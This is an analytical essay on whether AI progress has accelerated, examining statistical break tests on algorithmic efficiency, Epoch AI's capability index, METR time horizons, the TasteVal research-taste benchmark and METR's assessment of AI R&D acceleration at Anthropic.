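Each Llama family had only four models, and the estimates of k differed between families. The first generation gave 0.18 and efficiency growth of 5× a year, the second gave 0.20 and 4×, and Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and 20×. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range of efficiency growth to between 1× and 50× a year. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

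Other methods applied to the same collection of scores give quite different answers.

| Method | Annual efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| k from Llama families, most efficient models | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all models, most efficient models | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
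| Direct comparison of similarly capable models | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |

The third and fourth ranges do not overlap, although both are 95% confidence intervals, which account for chance variation but not for bias in the method. Estimating k from all models attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Direct comparisons avoid k but depend on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Taken at face value, this implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, a year.

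The equation also ties efficiency to the compute figures. On a log scale,

growth in efficiency = (growth in capability)/k − growth in compute

The rows for the Llama families are consistent with capability growth of about 0.59 units a year and compute growth of about 5.8× a year. Given k, the scores determine only the product of compute growth and efficiency growth, here about 34× a year. If compute actually grew only 3× a year, efficiency must have grown about 11×, not 6×. The estimate of k would not change, because Meta published the details needed to calculate the compute of its Llama models. If outsiders have increasingly overestimated the compute of closed models, they have overestimated compute growth and underestimated efficiency growth by the same factor. Correcting this would fit Kaplan's view that better algorithms have dominated recent progress.

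Compute figures imputed from benchmark scores cause a more basic problem, because the imputation assumes that a new model is as efficient as the older models used to fit the curve. Using these figures in the equation would give roughly the same b as before and hide any efficiency gains. An efficiency series should exclude them, even though this removes many of the latest frontier models.

### Gains that depend on scale

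The calculation assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for every developer. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They find that some of the largest gains grow with scale, including the gain from replacing LSTM networks with the transformer, the design behind current language models. Developers using the most compute became tens of thousands of times more efficient. For developers of small models, algorithmic progress was much closer to the pace of hardware improvements.

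In the equation, such an algorithm raises k. Suppose a new method raises k from 0.15 to 0.18 and performs the same as the old one at 10²¹ operations.

| Training compute with the new method | 10²¹ | 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the old method would need, relative to the new | 1× | 2.5× | 6.3× | 16× |

A developer that adopts this method and then raises its compute 5× a year would measure efficiency growth of 38% a year, even if nobody invented anything else. If compute growth then slowed, algorithmic progress would appear to slow too, and an analyst might count one change as two. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that gains may depend on scale but did not have enough data to test this.

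*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and works through an extreme version, in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. AI systems could then speed up algorithm research without immediately changing the capability trend. But the paper suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scales because compute was growing so quickly. If compute became scarce, they might look for different methods, so past data would be a poor guide to how much efficiency gains would slow.

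### Could a change in efficiency growth be detected?

If the rate of efficiency growth doubled on a log scale, an annual gain of 6× would become 36×, which is still within the published range of 1× to 50×. Separate estimates from before and after, with ranges this wide, could not establish that the rate had changed.

However, much of that range comes from not knowing k, and an error in k affects both periods. If k is constant, its value matters less for detecting a change than for measuring the rate. The next table assumes that compute keeps growing 5.8× a year while capability growth rises from 0.59 to 0.89 units a year.

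| Assumed k | Annual efficiency gain before | Annual efficiency gain after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 24× | 290× |
| 0.168 | 5.8× | 35× |
| 0.20 | 3.3× | 15× |

The slope of b rises by 0.30 in every row. When compute grows at a steady rate, k·ln(F) is a straight line, and subtracting a straight line cannot create or remove a bend. An analyst could therefore detect that efficiency growth had sped up without knowing whether the new rate was 15× or 290×.

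The delay formula from the previous section shows how long that might take. A 5% test reaches 80% power after about five months if passing noise is 0.05 capability units, seven record-setting models appear each year, the compute figures are exact, and the old trend and break date are known. If each compute figure is wrong by an independent factor of around 2.2, the wait rises to ten months. It rises to 15 months if only two of the seven models have a usable compute figure. The wait would be longer still if the old trend and break date had to be estimated.

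These waits are of little use if compute growth changes at the same time, because the change in b's slope is then

(change in capability growth) − k × (change in log compute growth)

Suppose capability growth rises by 0.15 units a year while annual compute growth rises from 5.8× to 16×. If k, the capability gain per natural-log unit of compute, is 0.12, then algorithmic progress (b) speeds up slightly. If k is 0.168 or 0.20, it slows down. An analyst who doesn't know k this precisely therefore can't tell whether algorithmic progress sped up or slowed down. An unnoticed drift in the errors of compute estimates can also hide the direction of the change. Data from more models would make the estimate look more precise without correcting these errors.

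Also, k may not have stayed constant in recent years. The Llama families predate the spread of reasoning models, and Epoch AI does not infer the compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores because the relationship may differ for them. If k changed when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, a bend in b at that date could reflect a different return on compute, extra compute used to answer, or faster algorithmic progress, and the equation cannot separate the three.

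## The 2024 acceleration in AI capability scores

The best-documented change of growth rate in AI is in capability scores, which do not depend on estimates of training compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024. A single straight line fits the scores badly, but it is much less clear what shape should replace it.

### Epoch AI's break

Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Its index, the ECI, normally excludes models from before 2023, but for this analysis Epoch AI included early models with as few as three benchmark results so that the data would cover more of the earlier trend. It then kept only the 17 models that scored higher than every earlier model.

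It fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend to these 17 points. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates, and chose the one that gave the smallest RSS.

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
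| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Epoch AI compared the bend with a single line using BIC and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a fixed penalty of 2 for each estimated parameter. The bend lowers AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converted these differences into an evidence ratio of 13.5 and a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the bend.

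### How strong is the evidence?

The two AIC values are enough to recover the F statistic. The bend adds two estimated quantities, a slope change and a date, and so pays 4 more in penalties. Since AIC still fell by 5.2, the fit term n·ln(RSS/n) must have fallen by 9.2. With 17 observations, the RSS of the single line is therefore e^(9.2/17) = 1.72 times that of the bend, and

F = (1.72 − 1) × 14 = 10

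where 14 is the number of observations minus the level, the slope and the slope change. Refitting the 17 published scores gives the same answer, with an RSS of 237 for the line and 138 for the bend.

If Epoch AI had chosen 8 April 2024 as the break date in advance, the 5% cutoff would be 4.6 and the p-value 0.007. But it searched for the date, so the higher sup-F cutoff applies. For these release dates and this search range, the geometric bound used earlier gives a cutoff of 9.4 or slightly lower and a p-value of 0.042 or slightly lower, so the break is narrowly significant at the 5% level.

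Neither cutoff is exact here, because both assume normally distributed errors with constant variance. The scores of the six models before the break typically differ from the fitted line by about 4 points, compared with 1.6 points for the 11 models after it. Using an error estimate that allows for this difference raises F to about 15, though such estimates are unreliable with so few observations.

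Both cutoffs also assume independent errors, but errors in a frontier series may be correlated because each record has to exceed the last. If only a fifth of each deviation carried over to the next record, the earlier correction would reduce F from 10 to 6.7, which is above the cutoff for a break date fixed in advance but below the cutoff for one chosen by searching. The test for permanent shocks, which uses the gains between successive records, gives a similar rise of about 8 points a year, but with a standard error of 6.

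Epoch AI checked this result by resampling the 17 points with replacement 2,000 times. A line with a bend scored better than a single straight line on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. This shows that the result does not depend on one or two models, but it does not measure the false alarm rate, because every sample is drawn from the same 17 scores. A bend that arose by chance in the original series would therefore carry over to the samples. The resampling also slightly exaggerates the evidence, because a typical sample contains only 11 different models, some of them repeated, while the formulas for AIC and BIC count 17.

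The geometric bound gives a rough idea of the false alarm rate. If the same search were run on 17 independent observations around a steady trend, BIC would select a bend up to 17% of the time and AIC up to 33%.

### Eight curves compared

Epoch AI noted that it had not compared the bend with smoothly accelerating growth. This is a serious gap because a smooth curve will eventually trigger any test for a break. Its April 2026 follow-up, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, compared eight shapes on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The shapes were a single line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen over time. The mildest curve grows like t·log(t), and the most extreme is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

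Epoch AI judged the shapes by how well they predicted models they had not yet seen:

1. Fit all eight to the data up to some date. For ECI, the first cutoff was June 2024.
2. Predict the scores of the models released over the next six months, and record the typical error.
3. Add one observation to the data and repeat.

A shape that has bent itself to fit noise will predict badly, so this method needs no penalty for extra quantities.

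Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models starts with a one-off jump and then rises two to three times as fast as the line for non-reasoning models. Several of the steepening curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. A single line did best for WeirdML, where the power to detect a break was low. Epoch AI also noted that WeirdML allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained for.

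Epoch AI drew up its list of shapes in 2026, after reasoning models had arrived, so the comparison was not a true forecast. Someone fitting curves in June 2024 could not have included a second line for a kind of model that did not yet exist. The six-month windows also overlap, so a few surprising releases can decide the ranking. Epoch AI tested for this by removing observations to see whether a different shape would rank first, and called the technique approximate.

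The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on such tasks. Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Little trend data exists for those abilities, though METR has begun to test some. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

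### A jump or a bend?

The preferred model changes both level and slope, whereas Epoch AI's first analysis allowed only a change in slope, with no jump in level. This matters for forecasts because only a change in slope keeps adding points over time. The next table shows five models fitted to the 17 record-setting scores. The AIC and BIC values for the first and third models are Epoch AI's, and all other values are new calculations.

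| Description | RSS | Estimated quantities | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 237 | 2 | 50.4 |
| Quadratic curve | 180 | 3 | 48.6 |
| Bend in April 2024 | 138 | 4 | 47.0 |
| Jump with the first reasoning models, same slope | 161 | 3 | 46.7 |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | 133 | 4 | 46.3 |

The last three rows have nearly the same BIC. The fourth row describes steady growth of 8.8 points a year with a single jump of 7 points in September 2024, and the data up to December 2025 fit that about as well as they fit a near-doubling of the growth rate. The tie depends on treating the arrival of reasoning models as a known date. If the analyst instead picked the date after looking at the scores, the BIC of the last two rows rises by 2.8. The quadratic's BIC is only 1.6 higher than the bend's, which corresponds to odds of about two to one in favor of the bend.

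Later scores help to distinguish a jump from a bend. With a jump alone, the record would have been about 155 in April 2026, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, released that month, starts at 159. For November 2026, a jump alone predicts 160 and a bend predicts 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison is slightly rough because Epoch AI has changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). But the score is 14 points above the jump-only prediction, which is far too large a gap for the new method to explain, so the slope must have risen, whether or not there was also a jump.

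A jump would also explain why Epoch AI's estimated break, in April 2024, comes five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The release falls just outside the 90% interval for the break date. A fitted line whose two segments must meet cannot jump, so it has to start climbing early to reach the higher scores. The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, extended backwards, cross in October 2023, and the best-fitting bend falls between that crossing and the release of o1-preview. The April date is therefore only weak evidence that something other than reasoning models caused the change.

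### The same break in other series

Ho and colleagues ran their slope-ratio detector on real scores and also found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 they had set for reporting an acceleration. When they added older models, the ratio fell to 1.7 and the break moved to the middle of 2024. Missing the threshold by 0.05 means little by itself, because the detector's false alarm rate averaged 38% in simulations. The result also provides little evidence beyond Epoch AI's, because ECI uses the same statistical model and much the same benchmark results.

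METR's time horizon comes from a separate set of tasks. As Ho and colleagues note, METR's original paper had already raised the possibility that the doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024. Epoch AI's joined line puts the change in October 2024 and its size at 40%. Refitting the line to the 15 record-setting models in Epoch AI's published table, with a bend at that date, gives an F of about 10, as with ECI. But almost all the information about the old growth rate comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3. The table lists GPT-2's time horizon as 0.04 minutes, and the rounding of that number alone could put F anywhere from about 8 to 13.

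METR reports doubling times for different starting years rather than a break date. The next table shows these doubling times in days for METR's original and revised task sets, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

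The doubling time shortens with every later start date, which would happen whether growth sped up abruptly or gradually. The evidence for this shortening depends on the task set, because the interval for models since 2023 included the long-run figure of 196 days with the original tasks but excludes it with the revised ones. The revision increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and hence a slightly different trend. It did not retest the models from before 2023, so the revised figure for the whole period combines old and new measurements.

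ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found the doubling time robust to errors in human times, but identified one bias that the available data could not rule out. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and time horizons would be growing faster than METR estimated.

METR changed its tests again in November 2026, adding tasks that take people much longer than any in the earlier set. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says the earlier plot showed a doubling every four months and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

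### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve, which rises steeply, passes an inflection point and then levels off, to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, so this fit implies that growth was fastest then and slowed afterwards. The mean squared error of their curve was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

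Most of that advantage comes from the choice of units. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons dominate the fit. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same at five minutes as at five hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable. They offer their curve as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

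A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so later models allow a direct check. In the original METR data, the record was 91 minutes in April 2025 and 110 minutes in July. A curve with its inflection point around those values has a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes in December 2025, though the interval extended down to 109 minutes. The later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and even the lower end of Cotra's interval for it, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling.

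Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model, which multiplies one logistic curve for base models by another for reasoning. Its second inflection comes in June 2026, so results from the AI models of early 2026 do not contradict it in the same way. Testing it requires accurate measurements of very long time horizons. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

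METR objects to logistic fits in general because the early part of the curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. A more specific problem is that a logistic curve's growth rate on a logarithmic scale falls from the start and has halved by the inflection point, whereas METR's doubling times had become shorter over the same years.

### What a frontier series does to a trend

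All these analyses rely mainly on record-setting models, and the rule for selecting them affects the slope. ECI's old slope is estimated from only six models, four of which appeared within 14 weeks in the winter of 2021–22. The other two are GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, which broke GPT-4's record almost a year later.

The result can depend heavily on one early score. If the analysis began with GPT-4, as it would with an index that excludes models from before 2023, the slope before April 2024 would fall to 2.7 points a year, the slope after it would be six times as steep, and F would rise from 10 to about 35. But Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133, and the version that OpenAI released three months later scored four points lower. Substituting that lower score reduces the ratio of the slopes from 6 to 2.5 and F from about 35 to 19. If an early score is too high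 by chance, the following months look stagnant, and normal progress after them looks like an acceleration.

The starting point also affects the comparison between reasoning models and other models. Across all 17 records, the line for reasoning models is 1.6 times as steep as the line for the others. Without the three models that came before GPT-3.5, it is three times as steep. Epoch AI's later estimate of two to three times comes from data that begin with GPT-3.5.

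How often developers release models also affects the record score. If scores contain temporary noise, the top score among many models tends to overstate capability more than the top score among a few. The higher score of two equally capable models is on average 0.56 standard deviations above their true level, and the highest of eight is 1.42 above. If the number of developers near the frontier rose from two to eight, the record would gain an extra 0.86 standard deviations, or 2.6 points if the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. Such a change could account for less than a quarter of the about 12 points that the steeper slope had added by December 2025.

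A period with more records also gets more weight in the regression. To check for this, Epoch AI's 2026 comparison repeated its fits on daily values, interpolated linearly between records, and on the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. Its broad conclusions held. Daily values are suitable for comparing forecast errors but not for significance tests, which would treat the roughly 1,400 days between the first and last of the 17 records as independent observations.

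The frontier's growth rate can rise even if every developer improves at a constant rate. If one company improves by 8 points a year and a rival starts lower but improves by 15, the frontier rises by 8 points a year until the rival overtakes the first company, and by 15 a year afterwards. With constant rates of improvement, the frontier's growth rate can't fall, because a developer can only overtake the leader by improving faster.

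nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments, argued in November 2026 that something related happened in 2024. In this account the frontier sped up because OpenAI did, while Anthropic's models show no acceleration that year. Epoch AI's scores broadly agree. OpenAI's best score rose by 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o in May 2024, and by 15 a year from then until December 2025. Anthropic's rose by 11.5 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and by 13.9 a year from there to Claude Opus 4.5. These slopes join single scores with wide intervals, but the contrast between the two companies is large. It suggests that the break reflects one company's new training method, which happened to set the pace for everyone, more than a change across the whole field.

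### Does capability have a natural scale?

A more basic objection to every result so far is that a slope is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of progress. Nobody knows whether they do for AI capability. Exams have the same problem, since someone who scores six out of ten in mathematics is probably better at it than someone who scores four, but not 50% better.

A change of scale can therefore remove the break. Epoch AI's fitted line bends at an ECI score of about 129. Counting each point above 129 as 0.54 of a point would make the fitted frontier a straight line without changing any model's rank. The opposite change would put a bend into a steady series. Models rank the same on either scale, so even a precise ranking cannot show which scale is right.

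The spacing of ECI scores depends on the assumption that expected scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It did about as well in cross-validation, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-curve, so the benchmark results give little reason to prefer one spacing over the other.

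The time horizon has a natural unit, but the objection still applies. Someone has to decide whether going from one hour to two is as much progress as going from ten hours to twenty, or from ten to eleven. Using the logarithm adopts the convention that every doubling is equal progress. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon is close to a linear function of their capability score, with an R² of 0.85. This might mean that both scales are sound, or that both have the same distortion.

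Changes in the tests could make steady progress look like an acceleration. Around 2024, researchers began publishing harder benchmarks that require many steps of mathematics, coding and reasoning, the kind of work developers were training reasoning models to do. METR's suite similarly combines very short software tasks with much longer ones. A long task is a chain of short steps, so a small improvement on each step greatly raises the chance of completing the task. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time finishes 12% of such tasks, and at 95% it finishes 36%. Both series could therefore seem to speed up as models moved from the old tests to the new ones, in which case the break in one would not confirm the break in the other.

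The first of several replies is to narrow the claim. An ECI point stands for a fixed change in the log-odds of success on a given benchmark, so if the index fits the scores, the break is a change in how quickly models improved on those tests. Someone forecasting when models will pass a particular test can use this result without a theory of capability. The break does not show that AI became more useful or more intelligent at the same rate.

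The known irregularity in METR's scale is also evidence against the acceleration being an artefact. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes should make steady progress seem to slow down once models pass 30 minutes. In the original METR data, the record rose from 5 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, when Epoch AI's break begins. Growth sped up at that point instead, so correcting for the irregularity should make the acceleration larger.

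Comparing companies also helps test whether the scoring scale explains the acceleration. If each point above 129 simply represented a smaller gain in capability, every developer's trend should steepen as its models pass that score. OpenAI's slope more than tripled there, but Anthropic's rose by only about a fifth, even though its models passed through the same scores in the same years.

That argument does not rule out benchmarks that favour a particular kind of model, since OpenAI was the first to release reasoning models and the new benchmarks suited them. An index restricted to benchmarks from before 2024 would avoid the problem if it could still tell recent models apart, but most benchmarks reach their ceiling within a few years or even months. WeirdML keeps the same tasks throughout and shows no acceleration, as expected if the acceleration elsewhere were an artefact of new benchmarks.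 However, a real acceleration would also have been hardest to detect in this series.

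## Claims of a further acceleration in 2025 and 2026

People were already asking about a second acceleration by the time analysts had documented the one in 2024, and the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supports its claim that AI progress is accelerating by noting that the doubling time of task lengths fell from seven months to four, but that was the 2024 change. A further acceleration would require task lengths to double in less than four months. The first model that seemed to show such a change was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

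### One model above the line

Anthropic tracks its models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method, AECI places internal and external benchmarks on a common difficulty scale. Its scores therefore do not match Epoch AI's exactly.

In the system card, or technical report, for its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic compared the slope of its frontier before and after two possible break dates.

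| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break ten weeks later more than doubled the estimated new slope, because the trend line then had to reach the same high score in two months instead of four and a half. Mythos was the only new frontier model after the later date, so the data contained almost no information about how fast growth would continue.

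Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In the model's system card, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, within the usual scatter, and Mythos was 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7 did not change the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos and the calculation uses only record-setting models. Its score showed that the jump had not spread to all of Anthropic's new models.

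In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four possible explanations for a single high score: a fluke, an unusually large training run, a gain in general skills for long tasks, and faster research thanks to AI. Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger.

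If AECI and ECI points are about the same size, the estimates of k in the section on algorithmic efficiency suggest that an extra 5.8 points would require roughly four times as much training compute as the trend implied, or between 3.4 and 7.6 times across the three Llama families. Training a model five times larger on the same data takes five times the compute, so model size alone could account for the gap. The gap would then be a level shift, unless Anthropic kept making equally large jumps in size.

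Whether Mythos shows an acceleration also depends on the comparison group. Todd reports that outside analysts who converted its score to Epoch AI's scale found it roughly on the trend for the whole field. Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the index, so Todd thought Mythos might simply have caught up.

Results from later models could distinguish a one-off step from a steeper slope. If growth had sped up at Opus 4.5 by enough to explain Mythos, the frontier would have been about 13 points above the old line by the end of September 2026. After a one-off step, it would have been about 6 points above. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the models public by early November were still consistent with a one-off step, but that Anthropic's unreleased models ruled it out. Adding those models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7× to 1.9×.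 Outsiders detect changes later than the developer can because they see a model only when it is released.

Later public data point in the same direction. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score of 174 is about 5 points above the post-2024 trend line, but this is again a single model, scored with Epoch AI's revised method.

### A formal break test

None of these comparisons corrected for a search over break dates. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made this correction for a narrower ability it calls experimental research taste, which is the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

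Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark has eight AI research tasks. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. They recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

They scored the attempts in two ways:

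- The compute multiplier measures how much computing a model saves. If a model needs 20 hours to match the result that the expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2. If the expert needed only 10 hours to match the model's final result, the multiplier is 0.25.
- The performance multiplier compares final results, however much computing they took. A simple baseline solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

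Jaffe and Sherburn then ran a sup-F test over every release date with at least three models on each side, and computed the p-value from a bootstrap with 3,000 artificial series. The test covered 17 models and selected 11 December 2025, the date OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Only six of the models came out before then.

| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
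| Bootstrap p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time before the break (95% interval) | 14.0 months (6.6 to 54) | 14.6 months throughout (8.4 to 29.8) |
| Doubling time after the break (95% interval) | 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) | No separate estimate |

The second column shows how searching for the break date raises the p-value. If Jaffe and Sherburn had named the date in advance, an F of 7.2 would have given a p-value of about 0.008, assuming independent normal errors. After allowing for the search, it is 0.12. This result does not establish that the performance multiplier grew steadily, because its largest F falls on the same date as the compute multiplier's, and with 17 models the test could easily miss a moderate change.

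The date of the break is less certain than its existence. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and attempts, the best date was 11 December in 48% of the samples and the release of GPT-5.4, three months later, in another 20%. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks, since a model's multiplier can differ between tasks by orders of magnitude.

### Why the two measures disagree

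Both measures come from the same attempts, so they must disagree because they convert results into numbers differently. Between o1 and GPT-5, the performance multiplier rose 2.4-fold, from 0.22 to 0.53, while the compute multiplier rose 1.7-fold, from 0.07 to 0.12. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, the performance multiplier rose 1.9-fold, to 1.01, while the compute multiplier rose sevenfold, to 0.84.

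This would happen if experts improve quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose an expert reaches 80% of the final score after 10 hours, 95% after 20 and 100% after 40. A model that improves from 80% to 100% raises its score by a quarter, but its compute multiplier quadruples from 0.25 to 1. Steady growth in final scores would then look like an acceleration in compute saved as models approached the expert's level. The saving would be real and matter to a laboratory that is short of chips. However, the break would partly reflect how the expert's progress slows, which is another version of the scale objection to capability scores.

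The compute multiplier has a further complication, because models far below the expert all get the same score and models above the expert get no extra credit for a better final result. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with one of three references from about the same time as the model: GPT-4, the human experts, or Claude Opus 5.0. They then estimate how the references compare with each other and chain the ratios together.

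An error in the ratio between two references would move every model on one side of their boundary by the same factor, creating a false level shift. The boundaries fall around the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026, so neither matches the break date, but an error at the second could still make growth after the break look too fast. If the link between the experts and Opus 5.0 put the four newest models 50% too high, and releases were evenly spaced, the true doubling time after the break would be about 3.9 months instead of 3.0. The link would have to be almost four times too high to bring the doubling time back to 14 months.

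Jaffe and Sherburn's checks also suggest that chaining did not create the break. They compared every model directly with the experts, changed the rules for linking references, and replaced the two separate lines with one line that bends. The median doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in every variation. At least 91% of resampled datasets showed a break in every variation except the one that left out the two newest models, where the share fell to 82%.

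Two assumptions remain untested. The bootstrap generated artificial series with independent errors, so the p-value does not allow for permanent shocks. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared one line with two, but not with a smooth curve. A single line ran below their data at both ends and above it in the middle, as it would if growth had sped up gradually.

They ran the same search with each model's ECI score in place of its release date. The break again came at GPT-5.2 (p = 0.003). The compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 points after. A general acceleration in capability would not produce this break, because it would speed up both quantities together. Either research taste began to improve faster than other abilities, or the compute multiplier became more sensitive near the expert's level.

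The paper appeared in October 2026, ten months after the estimated break, which is longer than the statistics required. The models scatter around the two fitted lines by about 0.3 log units, and about 14 of them a year came out after the break. With these values, the formula for how long a change takes to exceed the noise gives a delay of three to four months if the old trend and the break date are known. Searching for the date and estimating the old trend from six models would add to that delay. But nobody could run the test until Jaffe and Sherburn had built the benchmark's tasks and recruited the experts.

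### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct claim of a second acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3× or 3×.

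The main public evidence is AECI, where scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Mythos system card reported almost the same ratio, 1.86, for a break at Opus 4.5. That earlier estimate turned out to be about right, but in April it depended on a single high score, which a one-time jump in scores explained equally well.

The interval covers chance variation under one method of analysis. Under other reasonable choices of method, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1× to 2.9×. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4×. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration would come from an error in the starting point.

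"About twice as fast" therefore does not mean "at least twice as fast". If the 95% interval describes a roughly normal distribution on a log scale, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%, before allowing for the choice of method. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the conclusion was the judgement of most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

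Readers cannot check the rest of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redactions make the public argument weaker than the one METR considered, and readers cannot judge by how much. METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also cautions that much of the hidden evidence allowed several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

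### Evidence about causes

Larger training runs, closer tuning to benchmarks and faster research can all produce the same steeper AECI curve, so scores alone are not enough to identify the cause. These causes have different consequences for what happens next, and METR's access let it examine some of them separately. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders could not have reached that conclusion because of the errors in their compute estimates.

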